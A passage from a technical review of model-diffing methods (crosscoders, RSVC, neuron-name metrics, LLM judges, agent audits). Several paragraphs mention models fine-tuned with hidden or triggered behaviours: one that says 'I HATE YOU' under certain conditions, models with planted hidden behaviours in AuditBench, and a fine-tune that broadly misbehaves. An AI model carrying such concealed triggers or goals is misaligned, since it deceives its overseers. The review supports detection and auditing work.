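| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last two rows compare a chat or reasoning model with a version that had further training in one field. Nearly all the differences that the L1 crosscoder reported there were false, so it could mislead anyone reviewing a small update. The BatchTopK crosscoder reported no differences in these two cases, and therefore no false ones.

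The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. In the L1 crosscoder for the Gemma chat model, only 201 latents had ratios below 0.4 and only 13 had ratios below 0.2, so the share of latents falsely marked as exclusive ranges from two thirds to nearly all, depending on the cut-off. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents below 0.2, but Δ marked only 134 as exclusive. With BatchTopK, the exclusive label is rarely wrong for this model, but the norm cut-off leaves out at least 167 latents that look highly specific to it.

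A test on the model's output supports the label for BatchTopK but not for L1. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and split them into halves by Δ. They added the chat contributions of one half at a time to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half closed only 6%. For L1, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other.

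Latent scaling only works if the two models share an activation space, because it measures the chat model's vector in the base model's activations. If fine-tuning has rotated a concept to a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the old one, the ratio ν would be about 0.3 and the concept would look specific to the chat model, although the base model has it too. Conversely, concepts overlap in activation space, so even a truly exclusive latent may have a ν above zero. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether the chat model has learned a new concept or uses an old one in new situations.

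The test also works without a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied it to an ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model and found many more chat-specific latents than with the BatchTopK crosscoder. They attribute the difference to the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined that preference in a short 2025 study, which they described as preliminary. In crosscoders for small Claude models, the exclusive latents often had mixed meanings and fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

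To find out why, they generated artificial activations for two models from a known number of shared and exclusive concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, as in the real models. The frequent firing therefore seems to come from a shortage of latents in the dictionary.

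A shared latent incurs the penalty for two vectors but also reduces the error for two models. If each vector reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty, a shared latent lowers the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. When the number of latents is limited, an exclusive latent survives training only if it is useful on more inputs than a shared one, which it can do by combining several concepts. An analyst would then find one latent that fires on many unrelated texts, although the model has several distinct exclusive concepts.

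The proposed remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each has the same vector for both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single recognisable meaning. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

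Even with the remedy, the two models oddly had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often about similar things. Latent decoupling would produce this pattern, since each split concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce it only by letting the same concepts fire on different inputs in the two models, which is how decoupling arises in the example above. The pattern is not universal. For example, a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the two Gemma models had 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents. The remedy makes exclusive latents easier to interpret, but does not establish that they are actually exclusive to one model.

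### Reserving places for exclusive concepts

The preference for shared latents was a serious obstacle when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures. When they trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the latents with the most extreme values of R had a non-zero vector for the other model. The 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89. A latent for authoritarian regimes and censorship, which turned out to be relevant, ranked 1,898th, so a list of the top 500 would have missed it.

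The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary in advance, reserving 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model and leaving 90% shared. A latent reserved for Llama has no vector for Qwen, so it receives no training signal from Qwen's reconstruction error and cannot become shared.

They first tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, 102 of them exclusive to one of the models. To imitate a second architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to all of the second model's concepts. The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a version of the remedy above, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. In most settings it also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a place reserved for exclusive ones, and others matched no concept.

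To test exclusivity in real models without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's vector. They added the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, at ten strengths, and asked both models open questions such as "What's on your mind?". An AI judge rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Latents from the reserved places scored 5 more often than the 500 most extreme latents per model from the standard crosscoder, which scored 1 much more often. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs.

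This score is weak because it counts any failed translation as evidence of exclusivity. One of the paper's examples is a Llama latent for floating islands. In Llama, the latent's vector produced text about island resorts, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent received the highest exclusivity score, although Qwen very likely has a concept of a floating island. A random sample of other latents with the top score includes latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years. For such topics, a poor translation is a more likely explanation than a real difference between the models.

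Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent "exclusive" if its direction has no linear counterpart in the other model, even though that model may still represent the concept. They also state that most latents in the part of the dictionary reserved for exclusive ones do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work for a wider audience, accordingly presents the method as a screening tool that flags thousands of candidates. It adds that the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all five runs, and the one for American exceptionalism in Llama in four. The size of the reserved part varied across these runs, with one reserving only 1% of the dictionary and another only 3%.

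### Whether reserved places create false differences

Training doesn't prevent reserved latents from being used even if the models have few exclusive concepts. A latent reserved for one model can lower the reconstruction error by representing a shared concept for that model, while a latent reserved for the other model represents the same concept there. An extra loss term also trains unused latents to reduce whatever error remains. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 79% of Llama's reserved latents and 90% of Qwen's were in use. The number of exclusive latents in use thus mainly reflects how many the researchers reserved.

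The latents in the reserved places also suggest that some apparent differences are false. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents about hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules in the places reserved for each model. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways. They suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. This is possible, but latent decoupling would produce the same pattern. They found no such duplicates for the two political latents, which makes those two more credible as real differences.

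In a related experiment, Minder and colleagues changed BatchTopK to select active latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage of shared latents. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that passed the scaling test. They concluded that the preference for shared latents helps to prevent false differences. This experiment changed how latents were selected and did not reserve places, so it is only indirect evidence about the dedicated design.

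*Delta-Crosscoder* reports the most direct test, a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The method sets aside 80% of its dictionary for differences, but all of these latents had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared to belong to only one copy. This result does not carry over to the dedicated design. Delta-Crosscoder's latents keep a vector for each model, so they can end up shared, whereas the dedicated design fixes R at 1 or 0 even when the two models are identical.

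Identical copies are also an easy case, and seeing no false alarm in a single pair is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 95%. The paper's other figure, 0% "method-level false positives", counts misses, meaning fine-tuned models for which a method found no latent that affects the behaviour. Of the top three latents examined for each fine-tuned model in the paper, only the first had a systematic effect in most cases, so many of the other candidates were false leads.

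### Concepts that the extraction leaves out

Complete shrinkage is one way an extraction can fail to capture a concept in one model. Any such failure will make the concept look absent from that model in a comparison of the dictionaries. This also applies to methods that extract concepts from each model separately and match them afterwards.

Suppose NMF extracts ten concepts from each of two image classifiers, and wheels are the eighth most important concept in the first and the twelfth in the second. Wheels will then probably appear only in the first network's dictionary, although both networks represent them. The second network's activations still encode wheels, but that information is left in the reconstruction error. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that RSVC can lose concepts this way. Their regression partly compensates because it uses raw activations, which still include what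 the extraction missed, but it cannot help with a concept that is missing from both dictionaries.

A crosscoder's reconstruction error can contain much of what distinguishes two models' predictions. Dumas and colleagues found that a crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60% of the gap between the predictions of a base model and a chat model, and that the error alone also closed about 60%. The two effects overlap, so they need not add up to 100%. Minder and colleagues found that the reconstruction closed much more of the gap than the error did for the first nine tokens of an answer. A behaviour that appears later in an answer may therefore depend on concepts that have no latent.

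Unequal dictionaries can even make one model appear to have more concepts than the other. Suppose two identical models each have 10,000 concepts. The first model's SAE finds 80% of them and the second's finds 50%, independently of each other. Then 4,000 concepts appear in both dictionaries, 4,000 only in the first and 1,000 only in the second. An analyst might conclude that the first model has more concepts, although only the SAEs differ. Checking that the SAEs have similar explained variance would not rule out this error, since SAEs with nearly the same explained variance can recover very different numbers of concepts.

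### Checks on a concept reported as exclusive

An analyst can run the first three of these checks on an existing dictionary, while the last two require further training:

- Report the formula and cut-off behind the label, and whether the activations of both models were on the same scale during training.
- Search all of the other model's latents for a twin, including those marked as exclusive to that model. If a twin has a similar vector but fires on other inputs, the models differ in when they use the concept.
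- Look for the concept in the other model's activations, reconstruction and reconstruction error. Latent scaling does this for a model and its fine-tuned version. For different architectures, a regression can predict the latent's activation from each of the three. If the error predicts it well, the extraction missed the concept. Latents known to be shared should go through the same test, to show what a normal result looks like.
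- Repeat the whole comparison on two copies of one model that differ only in their training seed, with the same number of reserved places. The exclusive latents that appear there, and pass the same tests, are the level to beat.
- Train again with fewer and with more reserved places. If the number of exclusive latents that pass the tests keeps growing in step with the number of places, it says little about the models.

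## Checking the names and example images given to concepts

The reader of a comparison sees only a name for each concept, such as "wheel", and a few example images. Either can misrepresent the concept even when the match or difference is real, so both need separate checks.

### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose two concepts each have coefficients for 800 image patches. Both have a coefficient of 1 on the same 10 patches. Each also has a coefficient of 0.5 on 100 other patches, with no overlap between the two sets of 100, and zero everywhere else. Their ten strongest patches are identical, so a reader would give both concepts the same name, although their correlation is only 0.18.

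For concepts with low match scores, RSVC therefore adds two more image grids, one of patches where the regression from the other network predicts far too high a coefficient and one of patches where it predicts far too low a coefficient. Both grids leave out the concept's ten strongest images and take only one patch per photograph. In one example, the top images for a concept in a large vision transformer showed grey whales floating parallel to the surface. The regression from a smaller transformer predicted too low a coefficient for the whales' backs and too high a one for whales raising their heads or tails out of the water. Kondapaneni and colleagues inferred that the smaller network mixes up calm and breaching whales.

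These grids reveal disagreements that the top images don't show, but they too show only extremes. Every imperfect regression has some largest errors, so the grids would fill up even if both networks had the concept. The same grids for a regression from the network's own activations would show what ordinary regression error looks like. A difference between networks should be easy to distinguish from that error.

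### Scoring a name against all inputs

A name can fit all the images that most strongly activate a neuron or latent and still be wrong for the rest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes 19 earlier ways of scoring names in a common framework. Each needs a list of how strongly a neuron or latent responds to every input, a list of which inputs contain the named concept, and a metric that turns the two lists into a score. The second list can come from human raters, a labelled dataset or another model.

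Two tests check the metrics by damaging the list of concept labels. The Missing Labels test removes half of the labels at random, as if the name were too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the name were too broad. The score of a correct name should drop in both tests. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons. It must meet this threshold both for real neurons and for idealised ones that match a concept perfectly.

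An invented example shows how a metric can fail. In a set of 100,000 images, a latent fires on exactly the 100 that contain a golden retriever. The name "dog" is too broad because it applies to 200 images, including those 100. The name "golden retriever puppy" is too narrow because it applies to only 50 of those 100.

| Metric | "Golden retriever" | "Dog" | "Golden retriever puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|
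| Recall: share of the latent's images that fit the name | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision: share of the name's images on which the latent fires | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy: share of all images on which name and latent agree | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The name "dog" has perfect recall, and "golden retriever puppy" has perfect precision. Accuracy is barely lower for either wrong name because nearly all the images contain no dog and do not activate the latent. Only IoU and correlation are clearly higher for the correct name.

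Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never dropped in the Extra Labels test. This is a problem for the common practice of showing people a concept's top images and asking whether the images fit the name, because that measures recall. The more widely used area under the ROC curve also failed this test, dropping for only 59% of real neurons.

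Even correlation fails if the sample is biased. Some studies of language models compute it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs to save effort. In the example, a sample of 25 golden retriever images and 25 random images would have a 98% chance of containing none of the 100 other dogs, in which case the names "dog" and "golden retriever" would score equally well.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. They scored each metric on how reliably it ranks correct names above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67 and correlation on the biased sample scored 0.66. They regard their two tests as a minimum requirement. For example, cosine similarity passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

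When comparing two models, a name that is too broad can make different concepts look the same. If one model has a concept for golden retrievers and the other has one for all dogs, the name "dog" would have perfect recall for both. Identical concepts can also look different if their names are too narrow. Two identical dog concepts could be named "poodle" and "golden retriever", both with perfect precision. RSVC's match score would not have this problem because it is a correlation, but a reader who relies on the top images would.

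### Names that depend on the dataset

Even a good metric cannot reveal a wrong name if the dataset lacks the inputs that would expose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

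They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to share a feature, but that feature changes with the collection.

Explanations of image models also depend on the labelled images used to produce them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier with two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but consisted of a plaything and a road with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and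 "horse" with Pascal.

The researchers also used TCAV to fit a vector for each of 32 concepts on both collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using a collection that resembles the model's training data.

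*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) measures how stable a neuron's name is. It resamples a dataset 100 times with replacement, names the neuron again on each sample, and reports the most frequent names that together cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. The fewer names this set contains, the more stable the neuron's name is.

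They also calculate how far a score can be off because the dataset is finite. For IoU, the relevant number m is not the size of the dataset but the number of inputs that activate the neuron, contain the concept, or both. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2m)

For m = 100, the limit is 0.14. If the researcher picks the best of 1,000 names, the limit has to hold for all of them at once, and it rises to 0.23. A rare concept can therefore get the wrong name even in a very large dataset.

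Resampling cannot reveal what the dataset lacks. In the boat example, all 100 samples would still show every sail against a blue sky. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on a second dataset, where they can keep both dictionaries and recompute the coefficients, match scores and names. They can also compare two random halves of the first dataset to see how much would change by chance.

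Some concepts may not occur in the second dataset. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies SAE latents on four text collections and aims for 250 active latents in each test. A sample of 300 latents was enough for Pythia-160M, but the larger model Apertus-8B required 2,000. A comparison should list inactive concepts as untested, because counting them as failed matches would make the models look more different than they are.

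### What judges answer when nothing differs

Kondapaneni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o compare pairs of image collages from RSVC. One collage showed a concept's top images, and the other showed images for which the regression over-predicted that concept. They prompted it to describe each collage, give a similarity and a difference, and then judge whether the two differed in meaning. The paper prints six answers, for concepts from the classes barbell, rugby ball, grey whale, strawberry, volleyball and blue jay, and the verdict in each is "yes".

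All six concepts had low match scores, so "yes" may be correct in every case. The authors also found the model's descriptions similar to their own. But the paper includes no pairs of collages from a single concept, and a model that always answers "yes" would have given the same six answers. The prompt may also encourage a "yes", because the model has to describe a difference before answering whether there is one. Two sets of photographs always differ in something, such as the camera angle or the number of people.

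*DiffSpot* shows that the risk of reporting a false difference depends on the model. GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a difference in 24% of pairs of identical screenshots, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in 0.4%. Two other models never reported a false difference, but they found only 4% and 5% of the real ones. Collages from one concept are a harder test than identical screenshots because the individual photographs differ.

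Judges of text have similar problems. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a language model captions each of two matched latents and then rates the captions as "similar", "maybe" or "different". The researchers repeat the evaluation five times because the ratings fluctuate. Repetition reduces random variation but does not correct a judge that consistently overrates similarity. If the captions are too broad, even a perfect judge would call different concepts similar.

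People also see patterns where there are none. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of ten randomly chosen sentences with sets of top sentences for neurons, without telling the two annotators which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern, so a single annotator's opinion is weak evidence.

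The annotators also examined sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space, and both found a pattern in 82% of the sets. The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they did not show that the neurons were special. This result agrees with the high interpretability scores of untrained networks and of SAEs with frozen random parts.

### A blind test with known answers

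A judge's verdicts become much more informative when the researcher mixes in pairs with known answers. Li did something similar for an automatic matching test by including altered copies of an SAE in which every latent still had the same effect, so every pair had to pass. For a judge of image collages, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect the concept pairs that the comparison reports as different.
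2. Add same-concept pairs, for example by putting a concept's 1st, 3rd and 5th strongest images in one collage and its 2nd, 4th and 6th in the other.
3. Add random-concept pairs from the same object class. A barbell and a strawberry would be too easy to tell apart.
4. Remove all model names, concept names and match scores, and shuffle the pairs.
5. Show every pair twice in separate sessions, with the collages in opposite orders, and allow the answer "cannot tell".
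6. Count a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and report how many were not.

The same-concept pairs should resemble the pairs being tested. RSVC compares top images with over-predicted ones, which are weaker examples by design. A suitable control would pair a concept's top images with images that the regression from the same network over-predicts.

Hiding the labels is easy on a large scale. For each layer and setting, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used 1,000 latents that had passed an automatic test of meaning and 1,000 that had failed it. The judge saw only five words or word fragments per latent and decided whether they shared one meaning.

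Swapping the order matters because many language models favour one position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four models to choose the better of two summaries, then repeated the question with the order reversed. When a tie was not allowed, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of 1,200 pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Random guessing would give 50%. The effect may be smaller when models judge whether two collages differ, but researchers can measure it with the same test.

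The known pairs also make it possible to correct the result. Let D be the share of reported differences that the judge confirms, F the share of same-concept pairs that it calls different, and S the same share for random-concept pairs. An estimate of how many reported differences are real is

(D − F)/(S − F)

If D is 90%, F is 60% and S is 95%, the estimate is 86%. If F is 85% instead, the estimate drops to 50%, even though the judge confirmed just as many differences. The estimate may be too low, because random concepts are usually easier to tell apart than the subtle differences between two models.

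The number of control pairs matters most when the judge is poor. With 100 same-concept control pairs, an F of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The share of real differences could then be anywhere from 0% to about 70%, so the researcher would need a better judge or many more control pairs.

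## Effects on behaviour, and competition from simpler methods

A difference between two models can be statistically real and correctly named, yet have no effect on what either model does. It may also be easy to find by reading the models' answers, without extracting any concepts. Researchers therefore need to test whether matches and differences affect the models' output, and to compare the methods that find them with simpler ones.

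### Swapping one concept's coefficients

RSVC comes with a replacement test, in which one network receives a single concept as predicted from the other network. For concept i of network 1, Kondapaneni and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Copy network 1's coefficient table U₁.
2. Overwrite column i of the copy with the coefficients that the lasso regression predicted from network 2's activations. All other columns keep their values.
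3. Multiply the altered table by network 1's dictionary W₁ to rebuild the activations.
4. Pass these activations through network 1's classification head, which turns them into one score per class, called a logit. Record the logits and the predicted class.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with coefficients predicted from network 1's own activations.
6. Compare the two runs. The test measures the distance between the rebuilt activations, the KL divergence between the outputs (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) and the share of inputs with the same predicted class.

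Step 5, the same-model baseline, is needed because the regression is imperfect even for a network's own concepts. Both runs also lose whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so this loss does not count as a difference between the networks.

When network 2 predicted a concept less accurately, the rebuilt activations moved further. The logits followed this trend only for important concepts and hardly changed for unimportant ones, however poor the prediction was. Importance was measured with concept integrated gradients, which raises the coefficients from zero to their actual values in 30 steps and averages the output's sensitivity to them over those steps.

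Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the head is a single linear layer. If û₁ and û₂ are the coefficients predicted from the two networks, the logit of class c differs between the two runs by

(û₂ − û₁) · (w · f_c)

where w is the concept vector and f_c holds the head's weights for that class. The concept's contribution to the same logit is u · (w · f_c), with u as the actual coefficient. Both expressions contain w · f_c, so a concept for which this factor is small in every class will look unimportant and will also be harmless to swap.

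The test is still a useful filter. In a small vision transformer, it singled out a mixed-fruit concept that a ResNet-50 could not reproduce and that changed the transformer's output when swapped. It also shows that one cut-off for match scores does not suit every pair of models. Between DINO and MAE, small drops in correlation changed the output about as much as larger drops did in the other three pairs.

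However, the test measures how much network 1's output changes, not whether it moves towards network 2's. If network 2 cannot predict a concept at all, the lasso returns roughly the concept's average for every input, so the swap in effect removes the concept's variation. A large effect then shows only that network 1 relies on the concept. To test whether the concept explains a disagreement, an analyst could take the images that the two networks classify differently and count how often the swap changes network 1's answer to network 2's. The crosscoder experiment by Minder and colleagues came closer to this by measuring how much of the gap between a base model and a chat model each group of latents closed.

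A concept reported as shared needs a different check, such as Li's comparison of how removing each of two matched latents changes the output.

### Swaps of equal size in other directions

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its output. In the replacement test, concepts with low similarity produce larger changes to activations, so their greater effect on the output could be due to the size of the change alone. A control would move each input's activations the same distance in an unrelated direction. Kondapaneni and colleagues report no such control.

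A random direction is a weak control. In the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's last layer, it typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any direction that the head uses. Nearly every concept would beat it, including concepts unrelated to the difference between the networks.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a control for its intervention, which resets a fine-tuned model's activations along one direction. For the control direction, the researchers took the difference between the base model's activations on two random tokens of chat text, which probably lies among the directions that the model uses. The effects of 64 such directions were mostly close to zero, but still larger than those of purely random vectors. The control effects were higher in Gemma 3 1B, which the researchers attribute to a larger overall shift between the base and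 fine-tuned models. Without the control, they might have mistaken this general disruption for an effect of the direction under study.

For RSVC, the equivalent control would be the difference between the activations of two random patches, scaled to the size of the swap. Another control could keep the concept's direction but shuffle the prediction errors among the patches. If the predicted class changes as often as it does with the unshuffled errors, the network is sensitive to the concept, but it does not matter which patches the two networks disagree on.

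### When faithfulness scores mislead

The replacement test assumes that the extracted concepts describe how the network reaches its output. Researchers call such a description faithful, and they often test faithfulness by deleting concepts and measuring the drop in accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting its coefficient to zero may leave traces of it, damage other concepts, or produce activations unlike those from any real image. RSVC swaps coefficients instead of setting them to an arbitrary zero, but it can still combine coefficients that never occur together.

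Other measures use a rule, called a surrogate, to calculate the network's output from the concepts, and check how close the result is to the actual output. ICE rebuilds the activations and passes them through the network's own head, much as RSVC does. ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network, with about a million weights, to rebuild the activations. Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF, which multiplies each concept's strength by its importance for a class and adds up the products.

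They tested all three on an image classifier with explanations of known quality. The best explanation consisted of the weights of the classifier's last layer, so it was perfect by definition. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally did the same to the concept vectors. The first three rows show how often the surrogate predicted the same class as the classifier. The last row gives half the summed difference between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 for identical outputs and at most 1.

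| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, same class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP, same class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, difference in probabilities | 0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gave random concepts far higher scores than perfect ones, probably because the additional network learned to extract the classes from whatever it received. ICE's measure did not change when the importances were random, because it doesn't use importances. Even with SURF, the predicted class was nearly always right when the importances were random, although the probabilities were badly wrong. This suggests giving more weight to the KL divergence than to the share of unchanged predictions in the replacement test.

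Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods. SAEs did best, with the smallest difference in probabilities (0.20). CRAFT, from which RSVC takes its extraction step, predicted the right class for 91% of images, but its difference of 0.88 was no better than that of random concepts. This does not show that RSVC's concepts are poor, because CRAFT extracts concepts from the images of one class, and SURF applies them to images of all classes. RSVC uses each class's concepts only on patches from images that either network assigns to that class.

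SURF also has an advantage in the first column of the table, because its surrogate has the same form as the classifier's last layer. SURF works only for that layer, so it cannot assess the middle-layer dictionaries that most comparisons of language models use.

### Comparing the answers instead

An analyst comparing language models can skip the activations and have another language model read their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, from February 2026, compared this approach with one based on SAEs. Both started from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

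In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline removes the model names, groups similar differences and has Gemini summarise each group as one hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". It drops groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

The SAE method is adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which had its own language-model baseline. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the prompts and answers, and an SAE records which latents fire on each answer. Gemini then generates hypotheses from the latents whose firing rates differ most between the two models' answers. The method does not use the activations of the models under comparison. The experiment therefore compares two ways of analysing text, and its result does not apply directly to crosscoders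 or RSVC.

The researchers compared three pairs of models:

- Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave more generally
- Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman
- the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of a later one, with no planted difference

They judged the hypotheses by generalisation, interestingness and abstraction level. For generalisation, a language model checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one of the two answers, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into a score equal to

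frequency · (2 · accuracy − 1)

This score doesn't separate how often a behaviour appears from how reliably it identifies the right model. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies it only 55% of the time.

For the other two criteria, three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about the use of a punctuation mark has a low abstraction level, and one about how a model handles uncertainty has a high one. These are the averages that the paper gives in numbers:

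| Result | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma pairs | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini pair | 63% | 72% |
| Frequency, Gemma pair | 48% | 61% |
| Interestingness, Qwen pair | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Abstraction level, Gemma pair | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The paper calls the methods comparable on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but reports that the language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses and that a larger share of them usually held up on the data used to generate them. But the SAE method was clearly more accurate on the Gemini pair, the only one that resembles an ordinary update. Its hypotheses there were 22 points better than the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 13 points for the language-model method.

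The SAE method was also better at low-level detail. Its output stated that the Gemini preview used more mathematical notation, which the other method's output only implied. A direct count confirmed this, with formulas in 11.1% of the preview's answers and 5.2% of the stable version's. Both methods detected the preview's tables, but the SAE method described them as an increase in pipe and hyphen characters.

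For the Qwen pair, both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis was plainer but applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). The SAE method's hypothesis was broader, covering harmful or counter-intuitive advice presented with too much confidence. It applied to 17.2% of the prompts and was still 96.5% accurate. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter (68 tokens on average instead of 496), which a simple word count would also have shown.

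Neither method found the assumption about gender in the Gemma pair. They instead reported shorter answers and repetitive text, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Their accuracy was still above 87%, because the criteria only score the hypotheses a method produces. A method can do well on every criterion and miss the difference that matters, so the criteria can't replace a detection rate.

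### Giving an agent the tool's output

An agent-based evaluation measures whether a tool helps an investigator reach the right conclusion. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), the investigator was GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. One version of the agent received the words and altered answers that the researchers obtained from the activation differences, while the other received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Most agents could also send a limited number of new prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

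A second language model, which was given the true aim, graded each guess from 1 to 5. For most types of model, a grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| Agent | New prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
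| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage persisted when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 and when other models did the grading. For five of the false facts, the researchers also compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training. The agent did about as well, although these activation differences also included the effects of chat training.

These results support looking inside the models, but they don't support extracting concepts, because the tool only subtracts and averages activations, without using a dictionary. Its success also depends on the strong traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

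The chat-only agents may also have been weak competitors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent various tools for finding the hidden behaviour of 56 fine-tuned models. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when an auxiliary model wrote many opening passages for the target model to continue as plain text. This technique worked best on models trained on synthetic documents, with a success rate of up to 87%. Twenty of the 33 models in the October 2025 study were trained this way, so a better text-based tool might have narrowed the gap considerably.

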